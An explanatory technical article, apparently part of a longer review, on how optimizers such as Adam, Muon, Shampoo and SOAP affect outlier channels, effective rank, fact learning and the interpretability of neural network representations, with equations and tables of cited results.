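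Adam's advantage can depend on how the data lines up with the axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the data in the three-cluster problem by π/32 (less than six degrees). Adam then learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. A sign-like step moves every coordinate by the same amount, however small its gradient. After the rotation, a little of the strong horizontal signal leaks into the vertical coordinate, which can be enough to give that coordinate the same sign for every neuron, so the neurons no longer separate into different directions. Adam recovered its bent boundary when DePavia and colleagues first changed the parameter axes to match the main directions of the gradients.

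"Richer" in these experiments means that a network uses more properties of the input, or that a retrained last layer can recover more of them. The extra features could make the network harder to interpret if they overlap. Neither paper tested whether individual neurons became more monosemantic.

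## Muon: what orthogonalized updates do to representations

Adam rescales every weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once and has no preferred axes. Coordinate-by-coordinate scaling may cause outlier channels, but replacing Adam with Muon hardly reduced them by itself in a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, because other parts of the model and its training still treated individual coordinates differently. Muon also changes what a network learns in other ways, some of which could make the network easier or harder to interpret.

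### How Muon computes a step

For each weight matrix *W*, Muon first accumulates momentum, much as SGD with momentum does:

$$B_t=\mu B_{t-1}+G_t$$

Here $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1. Like any matrix, $B_t$ has a singular value decomposition, $B_t=USV^{\top}$. The columns of *V* are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular output directions. The diagonal matrix *S* holds the singular values, which give the strength of the link between each input direction and its output direction. Muon discards the singular values and keeps the directions:

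$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Suppose the gradient is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and there is no earlier momentum. Its singular values are $2+\sqrt2\approx 3.41$ and $2-\sqrt2\approx 0.59$. Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, three optimizers take these steps:

| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Singular values of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1), (1, 1) | 3.41, 0.59 |
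| Adam, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 |

Gradient descent moves the strong direction 5.8 times as far as the weak one. Adam's step is the all-ones matrix, which has one nonzero singular value, so it changes the layer's response to inputs along (1, 1) but not to inputs along (1, −1). Muon's step is the identity matrix, which moves both directions equally. When $GG^{\top}$ is invertible, $UV^{\top}$ equals $(GG^{\top})^{-1/2}G$, the form Singh's criterion requires of an optimizer that respects rotations.

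Computing a singular value decomposition for every matrix at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest version, we divide the matrix by the square root of its summed squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeat

$$X\leftarrow \tfrac32 X-\tfrac12 XX^{\top}X$$

Since $XX^{\top}X=US^3V^{\top}$, each round leaves the directions unchanged and turns every singular value *s* into $1.5s-0.5s^3$, which is closer to 1. In the example, five rounds raise the singular values from 0.99 and 0.17 to 1.00 and 0.89. Muon's standard code instead uses a fifth-degree polynomial that raises small values faster. It usually stops after five rounds, when the singular values are only roughly equal to 1. The procedure uses only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly.

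### Why Muon alone left the outliers in place

Park and colleagues tested Muon as part of a recipe called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. They trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The last column gives perplexity after they stored the weights, activations and attention cache in 4 bits by plain rounding.

| Hidden layers | Embeddings | Single-scale norm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
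|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Switching the hidden layers to Muon lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Much of the remainder came from RMSNorm's per-coordinate scales, which single out coordinates whatever optimizer trains the matrices. Park and colleagues replaced these scales with one learned number $\gamma$ for the whole vector:

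$$\text{SSNorm}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

This change alone reduced kurtosis from 1,575 to 67. $\gamma$ remained trainable because fixed scales either slowed early training or made later training unstable.

The embeddings were the other main source. In the usual set-up, Adam still trains the table that turns each token into its starting vector. That table writes directly into the residual stream, so large values that Adam builds up in one coordinate of the table appear in the same coordinate of the stream. Training the embeddings with Muon as well cut kurtosis to 361, but it made predictions slightly worse and would have slowed training by a further 6%. Park and colleagues instead put a learned square matrix between the embedding table and the stream, and another before the unembedding. Both matrices are initially orthogonal. Large values in one coordinate of the table then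 spread over many coordinates of the stream, much as the random rotations in OrthoAdam keep layers from sharing axes. After training, the extra matrices can be multiplied into the embedding and unembedding matrices, which leaves a standard transformer.

Kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training only when the model had all three changes. Park and colleagues infer that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere in it, which fits the idea that residual connections let outliers accumulate.

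The table doesn't include a run with Adam and both architectural changes, so it can't show that Muon was necessary. Kaul and colleagues provide better evidence that it was. In their 130-million-parameter models, Adam still produced a kurtosis of 140 with a single-scale norm and a modified softmax. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on at least one other.

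### The trillion-token run

Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe and an Adam baseline on one trillion tokens each. The recipe model's kurtosis stayed low throughout training. After 4-bit rounding, the recipe model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while the Adam model fell to 26.5, close to guessing on several of the multiple-choice tests.

Muon reached 97.9% of Adam's training speed and needed an estimated third less memory, since it stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. But the resulting model was slightly weaker. Before any rounding, the Adam model averaged 45.9 and the Outlier-Safe model 44.4, with Adam ahead on nine of the ten benchmarks. The two had been almost level at 100 billion tokens (41.5 and 41.4). The 2% slowdown therefore understates the drawbacks at this scale, although with one run of each kind, part of the gap could be due to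 chance or tuning.

Park and colleagues found that, despite the change in geometry, many attention heads in the Outlier-Safe model still put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern that some earlier work had identified as a cause of extreme activations. The query and key vectors of such heads had very large values in a few channels in the Adam model, but moderate values spread over many channels in the Outlier-Safe model. This supports the suspicion that removing outlier channels can relocate a function without removing it. The function would then be harder to spot in single coordinates, though not necessarily with an SAE.

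The nonlinearity gives MLP neurons special axes under any optimizer. In Park and colleagues' plots of the trillion-token models, neuron activations in the 22nd layer reach into the thousands with the Outlier-Safe recipe and stay below 100 with Adam. Rotating the neuron activations before 4-bit rounding also improved the recipe's perplexity in the smaller test, from 19.6 to 13.5, which suggests the activations were spread very unevenly. The near-zero kurtosis evidently applies only to the residual stream. Park and colleagues were studying quantization and didn't try to describe neurons or train SAEs, so it's unclear whether the neurons with very large values are selective or useless.

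### More directions in use

An even update might also lead a network to use more of its available dimensions. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) measured this in the MLP neurons of GPT-2-style models with about 160 million parameters. Jha and Reagen trained models with eight different numbers of neurons per MLP layer, using several optimizers for each.

For each layer, they found the principal directions of the neuron activations and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each one. Two kinds of effective rank then measure how many directions the variance covers:

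$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},\qquad R_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad R_{\text{soft}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If four directions share the variance equally, both ranks are 4. If one direction holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, the soft rank is 2.6 and the hard rank is 1.9. The hard rank falls further when a few directions dominate.

Jha and Reagen fitted a power law, $R\propto D^{\beta}$, to the rank $R$ at different widths $D$, separately for common, medium and rare tokens. Each group makes up about a third of the text. The table gives $\beta$ for the hard rank. Dion, like Muon, orthogonalizes updates, but it limits their rank, here to a half or a sixteenth of the maximum.

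| Tokens | AdamW | Muon | Dion, 1/2 | Dion, 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Rare | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Doubling the number of neurons raises the hard rank on rare tokens by about 36% with an exponent of 0.44, and roughly doubles it with an exponent of 1.02. The pattern held for rare tokens at 350 million parameters (0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon), and tuning the learning rate didn't close the gap. The power law fits some of the AdamW data poorly, particularly for medium tokens, so the ordering of the optimizers is more reliable than the exact exponents. The low figure for Dion at one sixteenth also means that orthogonalizing the update isn't enough by itself, because the update has to reach many directions.

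Muon usually reaches a lower loss than AdamW in the same number of steps, so its higher rank might just reflect better training. Jha and Reagen tested this by training AdamW for 12,000 steps, which brought it to about the same perplexity as low-rank Dion after 6,000. AdamW's exponent over all tokens fell from 0.29 to 0.03, while Dion's was 0.50. So two models can predict about equally well and still use their width very differently. Because the test used Dion, it doesn't show how much of the gap between AdamW and Muon would remain at equal loss.

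A higher effective rank may or may not make a layer easier to interpret. Suppose a layer stores 4,000 features in activations that effectively fill 1,000 dimensions, and a different optimizer raises the number of dimensions to 2,000. If the layer still stores 4,000 features, there are two per dimension instead of four, which leaves more room to keep them apart. If it now stores 8,000, the crowding is the same and there are twice as many features to explain. Effective rank can't distinguish these cases because it measures how variance spreads over directions, not the number of features.

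The ranks also don't show whether single neurons are interpretable, since rotating the neuron activations would leave both ranks unchanged while turning monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones. And a few extreme directions can keep the hard rank low. If one direction has half the variance, the hard rank can't exceed 4, however the remaining variance is spread. Part of Muon's advantage could therefore come from weaker dominant directions rather than additional features. Jha and Reagen didn't examine what any direction represents, so their results don't settle which explanation is right.

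### Rare facts and wider margins

One reason to expect additional features is that Muon helps networks learn things that seldom occur in the training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, treat a weight matrix as a lookup table for facts:

$$W=\sum_i e_{o_i}e_{s_i}^{\top}$$

The vector $e_{s_i}$ might stand for "the capital of France" and $e_{o_i}$ for "Paris". If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, multiplying *W* by one $e_{s_i}$ returns the right answer and nothing else. In a simple version of the problem, the gradient is the same sum with each fact weighted by its frequency, and these weights are the gradient's singular values. If one fact is 100 times as common as another, gradient descent initially learns it 100 times as fast, while Muon discards the weights and learns both at the same rate.

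Adam can do the same if each fact has its own coordinate, since a sign-like step also ignores size. If facts share coordinates, Adam's step can blur them together, as in the earlier example with the all-ones matrix. Wang and colleagues prove that for a large number of facts, one step of Muon learns the worst-learned fact almost as well as the best, regardless of the choice of axes. A simplified Adam does equally well with some choices of axes, but with others it learns some facts much less well than the rest.

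In one experiment, researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model with different optimizers on biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. With every optimizer, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. Muon did much better than Adam on the rare ones, and its advantage shrank as the frequencies became more equal.

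Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon when trained on ordinary web text. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. It was 3.586 when Muon was used only for the MLPs and the attention matrices that carry information between tokens (the value and output matrices), and 3.893 when Muon was used only for the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the MLPs and the value and output matrices, which earlier research had identified as storing facts.

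Muon can balance how fast a model learns different kinds of information, even when every fact is equally common. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small attention model that has to combine a subject (France) with a relation (capital). With *S* subjects and fewer relations, *R*, gradient descent takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subject information as the relation information. An idealised Muon learns both in about the same time. An idealised Adam can learn them together or in either order, depending on the axes of the token embeddings.

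These results suggest that a Muon-trained model stores rare facts more strongly than an Adam-trained one. That might make the facts easier for an interpretability tool to find, but there would also be more for the tool to find. The theory barely covers superposition, because both papers assume perpendicular vectors, which require at least one dimension per item.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* comes closer to measuring legibility. It trained linear probes on the activations at each layer of image classifiers and language models and computed the margin, which is roughly the gap between the score of the correct answer and the scores of the other answers. Margins were larger with Muon than with Adam at nearly every layer, and the activations had a higher effective rank. The Muon models were also more robust to corrupted images and text.

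A wide margin lets a linear probe identify the right label more robustly, which helps someone who already knows what to look for. It doesn't help discover unknown features, and a probe can combine hundreds of polysemantic neurons to get its answer. The paper didn't test whether people or language models could describe the neurons more accurately.

### What a network loses by learning everything at once

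Learning strong and weak patterns at the same rate removes gradient descent's tendency to fit the strongest ones first. Researchers call this tendency a simplicity bias because the network learns simple solutions before complicated ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* finds that in a simple linear network, learning a pattern of strength *s* takes time proportional to $1/s$ under gradient descent and $\sqrt{s}$ under a simplified Muon. For patterns of strengths 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while the simplified Muon takes a third as long.

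That bias can lead to a solution with a shared structure. In one experiment, a network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, each with its own encoder or decoder, all connected through one hidden layer. Every input–output pairing involved the same task of mapping the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD also got the other pairings right, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the true dimension of the task. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but failed on many of the rest, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank. Similarly, a two-layer transformer generalized to related but unseen data when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon.

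Here a higher rank made the network harder to understand. In the SGD network, explaining one mapping accounts for every pairing. The Muon network has memorised pairings separately, so a correct explanation of one may not apply to another. But both experiments compare Muon with SGD, which trains language models too slowly to be a practical alternative, and they don't show whether Adam would have found the shared solution.

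A network that learns everything at once may also pick up misleading cues. The same paper lit one pixel in images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the answer. When the digit and the pixel pointed to different answers, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the digit and the Muon-trained one mostly followed the pixel. But the result depended on the pixel's brightness. A faint pixel was the weaker pattern, so SGD tended to learn it later. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned the shortcut first and Muon did better on digits alone. This may explain why the coloured-patch experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues counted against SGD.

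### The fine-tuning gap

Muon's advantage in training loss doesn't always carry over to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens. They then ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments, measuring how well each model learned the new task and how much of its original ability it lost. Before fine-tuning, the Muon models had lower loss than the AdamW models at every amount of data. Muon also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did when there was enough.

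The crossover came sooner in larger models. With fine-tuning on mathematics questions, it occurred at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 for the 600-million-parameter one. Developers often train on far more tokens per parameter. SmolLM 2, one of the open models in Park and colleagues' comparison, has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter. It is unknown whether the trend continues at that size.

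This seems to conflict with the finding that Muon's features transfer better, since the language models in that study were also trained on a fairly large amount of text for their size. But that study evaluated language models by their perplexity on the new task, while the fine-tuning study also measured how much its models forgot.

The fine-tuning study uses a margin-to-spread ratio to explain the reversal. For each prediction, the ratio is the gap between the correct answer's score and the average wrong answer's score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. When the ratio is higher, a small disturbance is less likely to push a wrong answer to the top. In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little pretraining data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot.

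The supporting theory allows more facts than dimensions, so their vectors overlap as they do in superposition. The wrong answers' scores then vary partly because facts interfere with one another. After one step from zero, Muon's ratio falls below gradient descent's once there are enough facts per dimension, and gradient descent's ratio approaches $3\pi/8\approx1.18$ times Muon's. Treating all directions equally therefore looks less helpful when features have to overlap, which is what makes language models hard to read. The theorem covers gradient descent but not Adam, and a score that is less robust to disturbance isn't necessarily harder to interpret. The fine-tuning experiments also don't settle whether Muon-trained models change more internally, which would make descriptions of their features go out of date sooner.

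## Second-order optimizers and the axes they choose

Adam scales its steps along the fixed axes of the weights, and Muon has no preferred axes. Second-order optimizers rescale their updates using an estimate of the loss's curvature, or of how the gradients of different weights vary together. The best known for neural networks are K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP. SOAP runs Adam along axes that it computes from the gradients, so comparing it with Adam helps show whether outlier channels come from Adam's scaling itself or from the axes it uses. In experiments on small language models, changing the axes removed most of the outliers and also lowered the loss. These experiments didn't test whether it also made features easier to read.

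### What K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP store

Curvature describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Newton's method divides out this effect by multiplying the gradient *g* by the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta H^{-1}g$$

The off-diagonal entries of *H* measure how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. Suppose a model predicts $w_1+w_2$, both weights start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Raising either weight alone by 1 would fix the error. An optimizer that computes each weight's update separately raises both by 1, so the prediction overshoots to 2, while one that accounts for the interaction can raise each by 0.5.

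A 768 × 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries, so its Hessian would have about 5.6 trillion. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates the Hessian with two much smaller matrices per layer. One is the average of $aa^{\top}$, where *a* is the layer's input, and the other is the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC multiplies the weight gradient by the inverse of each matrix, one on each side.

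Shampoo needs only the weight gradient $G_t$. It keeps one matrix for the correlations between the gradient's rows and one for those between its columns:

$$L_t=\beta L_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,G_tG_t^{\top},\qquad R_t=\beta R_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,G_t^{\top}G_t$$

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4}$$

The factors $L_t^{-1/4}$ and $R_t^{-1/4}$ are the left and right preconditioners. They shrink the step along directions in which recent gradients have been large.

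Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, found a simpler way to describe this. The eigenvectors of *L* and *R* define a new set of axes. In those axes, an idealised Shampoo with slightly different exponents takes the same step as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam that stores one squared-gradient average per row and one per column. To see why, let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of *L* with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The average squared gradient of row *i* in the new axes is

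$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_i^{\top}G\rVert^2=u_i^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]\,u_i=\lambda_i$$

so Shampoo's eigenvalues are exactly the averages that Adafactor would store. SOAP replaces Adafactor with ordinary Adam. If the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the eigenvectors of *L* and *R*, its step is

$$G'=Q_L^{\top}GQ_R,\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,Q_L\,\text{Adam}(G')\,Q_R^{\top}$$

If $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ were both the identity, SOAP would be Adam. Because both matrices come from the gradients, rotating a layer's inputs or outputs also rotates SOAP's axes, so SOAP doesn't favour the coordinates of the residual stream. However, Vyas and colleagues still train one-dimensional parameters, such as normalisation scales, with AdamW, and they keep the original axes for very long dimensions, such as the vocabulary side of the embedding table.

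### What Shampoo's history adds to Muon's step

Without its running averages, Shampoo takes the same step as Muon. With only the current gradient $G=USV^{\top}$, the preconditioners become $US^{-1/2}U^{\top}$ and $VS^{-1/2}V^{\top}$, so

$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4}=US^{-1/2}\,S\,S^{-1/2}V^{\top}=UV^{\top}$$

In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) switch off Adam's moving averages in the same way to derive the norm-based view of Adam described earlier.

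Shampoo's gradient history matters when the current gradient is unlike recent ones. Suppose recent gradients were diagonal matrices with diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the current one has entries 1 and 1. Ignoring momentum, Muon's step has entries 1 and 1. Shampoo's *L* and *R* both have entries close to 16 and 1, so its step has entries of about 0.25 and 1, and is smaller along the direction where gradients have usually been large.

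In *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) measured how far real updates are from having equal singular values. The largest singular value was about 12 times the average for Adam, two to three times for SOAP, and almost equal to it for Muon. They also trained a 162-million-parameter GPT-2 for 10,000 steps with each optimizer, using the same data order and starting weights but tuning four settings separately for each optimizer. In the table, the number after SOAP or Shampoo is the number of steps between updates of the axes or preconditioners. The last column combines their measurements of speed and steps to roughly compare the optimizers at equal loss.

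| Optimizer | Validation loss | Time per step (Adam = 1) | Time to equal loss (Adam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.982 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 1.07 | about 0.87 |
| Shampoo-10 | 2.963 | 3.2 | about 2.6 |
| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 1.07 | about 0.81 |
| SOAP-100 | 2.946 | 1.2 | about 0.87 |
| SOAP-10 | 2.939 | 3.1 | about 2.1 |

SOAP made the most progress per step, but updating its axes every 10 steps took more time than it saved. Shampoo failed to converge when it updated its preconditioners only every 100 steps. These timings depend heavily on hardware and implementation. Park and colleagues' Shampoo, for example, ran at about three quarters of Adam's speed.

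SOAP reached a lower loss than Muon, even though Muon evens out the singular values most accurately, so evening them out can't be the only reason these optimizers beat Adam. Frans and colleagues attribute the difference to variance adaptation, which means dividing by a running average of squared gradients instead of using only the sign. Adding it lowered the loss in all three families they tested.

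Variance adaptation could also bring outlier channels back, depending on the axes it uses. SOAP applies it in the rotated axes. AdaMuon orthogonalizes the update as Muon does, then scales each weight along the original axes, so it again treats individual coordinates as special. In a blog post, Frans (2025) calls the choice of axes for this scaling a promising open problem, but considers only training performance. A lower-overhead version of SOAP, which rotates only the input side of each matrix, kept most of the improvement in loss but raises a similar concern. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the output side is the stream, so this version would again work in the stream's own coordinates.

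SOAP also needs much more memory than Adam. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, Adam's two running averages contain about 4.7 million numbers. SOAP stores those as well as *L*, *R* and their eigenvectors, for a total of about 25 million numbers.

*OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimizers, describes SOAP as tolerant of out-of-date axes because its squared-gradient average still changes at every step. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that out-of-date axes can make training unstable when each step uses a very large batch of text. With axes computed from old gradients, a 621-million-parameter model's loss spiked repeatedly before settling down, and training an 8-billion-parameter model failed. Recomputing the axes at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem. In a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active on each token,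 an improved SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of training. Khona and colleagues studied loss and stability, so their results don't show whether SOAP still suppresses outliers in models of this size.

### Rotating Adam's axes reduces outliers

He and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence that second-order optimizers reduce outliers. They trained 130-million-parameter transformers on code with two diagonal optimizers, AdamW and Adafactor, and with the same two running in Shampoo's eigenbasis. Rotation greatly reduced the outliers in both cases. Since the rotated optimizers still scale each coordinate separately, scaling alone can't explain the outliers. The scaling has to act along axes that the layers share, which agrees with the random-rotation experiments of Elhage and colleagues and of Kaul and colleagues. But SOAP's rotations also speed up training, whereas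 random ones usually slow it down or have little effect.

Architecture matters too. The standard Pre-LN design puts a LayerNorm before every attention block and MLP. He and colleagues designed the Outlier Protected block, which removes these LayerNorms and compensates with two other changes. It scales down what each block adds to the residual stream, so that activations don't grow too much with depth. It also normalises the query and key vectors, which stops attention heads from putting all their weight on one token and destabilising training. An optional third change rescales the input to the MLP's nonlinearity.

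They compared these designs, and an earlier one with gated attention, in 125-million-parameter models trained on about 12 billion tokens. Kurtosis here is computed across neurons and averaged over layers, and its minimum possible value is 1. The last column gives perplexity after the weights and activations are converted to 8 bits.

| Design | Optimizer | $\epsilon$ | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
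|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | AdamW | $10^{-8}$ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-LN | AdamW | $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Pre-LN | SOAP | $10^{-8}$ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | $10^{-8}$ | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.0 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | $10^{-5}$ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.5 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | $10^{-8}$ | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | $10^{-8}$ | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.6 |
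| Outlier Protected | AdamW | $10^{-5}$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | $10^{-8}$ | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

Replacing AdamW with SOAP at the same $\epsilon$ cut the Pre-LN model's kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and its perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. The better AdamW run, which used a different $\epsilon$, had a kurtosis of 43.6 and a perplexity of 15.19. Combining SOAP with the Outlier Protected block lowered kurtosis to 1.2, close to the minimum. With gated attention, SOAP reduced kurtosis no more than a larger $\epsilon$ did.

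Adam's $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the steps of weights with small gradients. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ makes steps about 11 times smaller for a weight whose typical gradient is $10^{-6}$, but only 1% smaller for one whose typical gradient is $10^{-3}$. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore makes Adam behave more like SGD for weights with small gradients. Raising $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis in all three designs without hurting perplexity. In a 7-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, it also cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but significantly slowed training.

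Raising the maximum learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 also increased kurtosis, from 46.7 to 61.4 in the Pre-LN model and from 7.1 to 12.0 in the Outlier Protected one. In separate tests on code, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing convergence. Some differences in kurtosis between published models may therefore come from tuning, even when the models use the same optimizer.

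The effect of normalisation depends on the optimizer. With AdamW, He and colleagues found outliers with every kind of normalisation they tried, and kurtosis was highest with one that had no learned scales. But Kaul and colleagues and Park and colleagues found that per-coordinate scales had a large effect once they replaced Adam. Adam and per-coordinate scales are probably each enough to single out coordinates, so removing one has little effect while the other remains.

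The Outlier Protected block works in larger models, but He and colleagues tested it there only with AdamW. At 7 billion parameters, peak kurtosis stayed under 10 and the loss matched the Pre-LN model's. It's less clear that second-order optimizers are enough to keep kurtosis low in large or deep language models with standard blocks, because Ji and colleagues' 24-layer transformers still had high kurtosis with KL-Shampoo.

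The effect extends beyond language models. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*, trained four image-compression networks with SOAP instead of Adam. Kurtosis fell by 70% to 93% in one encoder layer, but by only 15% to 43% in the encoder's final output. The networks also lost less quality when stored in 8 bits.

### What a fall in kurtosis leaves open

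An identity that He and colleagues derived shows why lower kurtosis needn't mean better-organised activations. Let *X* contain the activations of *n* inputs in *d* coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\,\text{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side is large when a layer maps different inputs to similar vectors. Then either a few coordinates dominate, which raises the kurtosis, or many coordinates vary together, which raises the other term on the left.

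Suppose a layer turns every input into the vector (1.41, 0), so its output can't be used to distinguish inputs. Rotating the vector to (1, 1) doesn't change this, but it lowers the kurtosis from 2, the maximum for two coordinates, to 1, the minimum. The correlation term grows to make up the difference.

In a 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-LN model trained with AdamW, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked at over 1,000, also gave different inputs the most similar vectors. He and colleagues found that this link between kurtosis and similarity depends on whether the optimizer is diagonal. SOAP's low kurtosis therefore doesn't show that a layer separates inputs better, let alone that its features are easier to identify.

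### Designing optimizers for the solutions they reach

Reducing outliers was a side effect of optimizers that people had built for speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimizers to give networks particular properties, even if training takes longer. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can reach different ones. If it had a single lowest point, the optimizer would affect only how quickly training got there. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those it can learn in practice.

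One example is an optimizer that favours sparse weights by multiplying each weight's gradient by the weight's size raised to some power. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay near zero unless the network needs them to lower the loss, and deleting many of them after training does little harm. The method slows training and needs careful tuning.

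Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the architecture, or how it represents its weights, could achieve the same result, but they argue that some properties may be easier to build into the optimizer. Someone fine-tuning an existing model can also change the optimizer much more easily than the architecture. Pascanu and colleagues add that every optimizer already favours some solutions, so it's better for researchers to choose these deliberately than to avoid hand-picking what a network learns.

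Their other example concerns forgetting. Gradient descent treats weights separately, so it tends to overshoot, as in the two-weight example above. They suggest that this overshooting spreads a network's representations over more dimensions than the task needs, and that a non-diagonal optimizer would avoid this, so later tasks would interfere less with earlier ones.

They tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. In one experiment, networks with a single hidden layer learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Shampoo gave higher average accuracy across the three tasks than SGD or AdamW. It also gave activations with a lower effective rank in the network with 100 hidden neurons.

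In another experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, without seeing earlier digits again. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. The one trained with Shampoo also forgot, but retained some ability on earlier pairs. Its activations for different digits had lower cosine similarity than those of the Adam-trained network. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as "more akin to thought experiments" than a contribution to methods.

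### Does less overlap make features easier to read?

Shampoo's representations take up fewer dimensions and keep the digits further apart, but neither property is enough to conclude that they are easier to interpret. A rotation could make the individual neurons polysemantic while preserving both properties. Pascanu and colleagues call the representations "localized" because the activations occupy fewer dimensions, not because each concept uses only a few neurons.

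An optimizer can also reduce the overlap between classes, and so appear to separate them, merely by shrinking a component they share. Suppose the average activations for two digits are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, almost entirely because of the shared first coordinate. Removing that coordinate lowers the similarity to 0 without changing the two coordinates that distinguish the digits. Digit classes are also not the same as features. A network might represent slant, loops and stroke thickness, and it could keep the ten digits well apart while mixing these features together.

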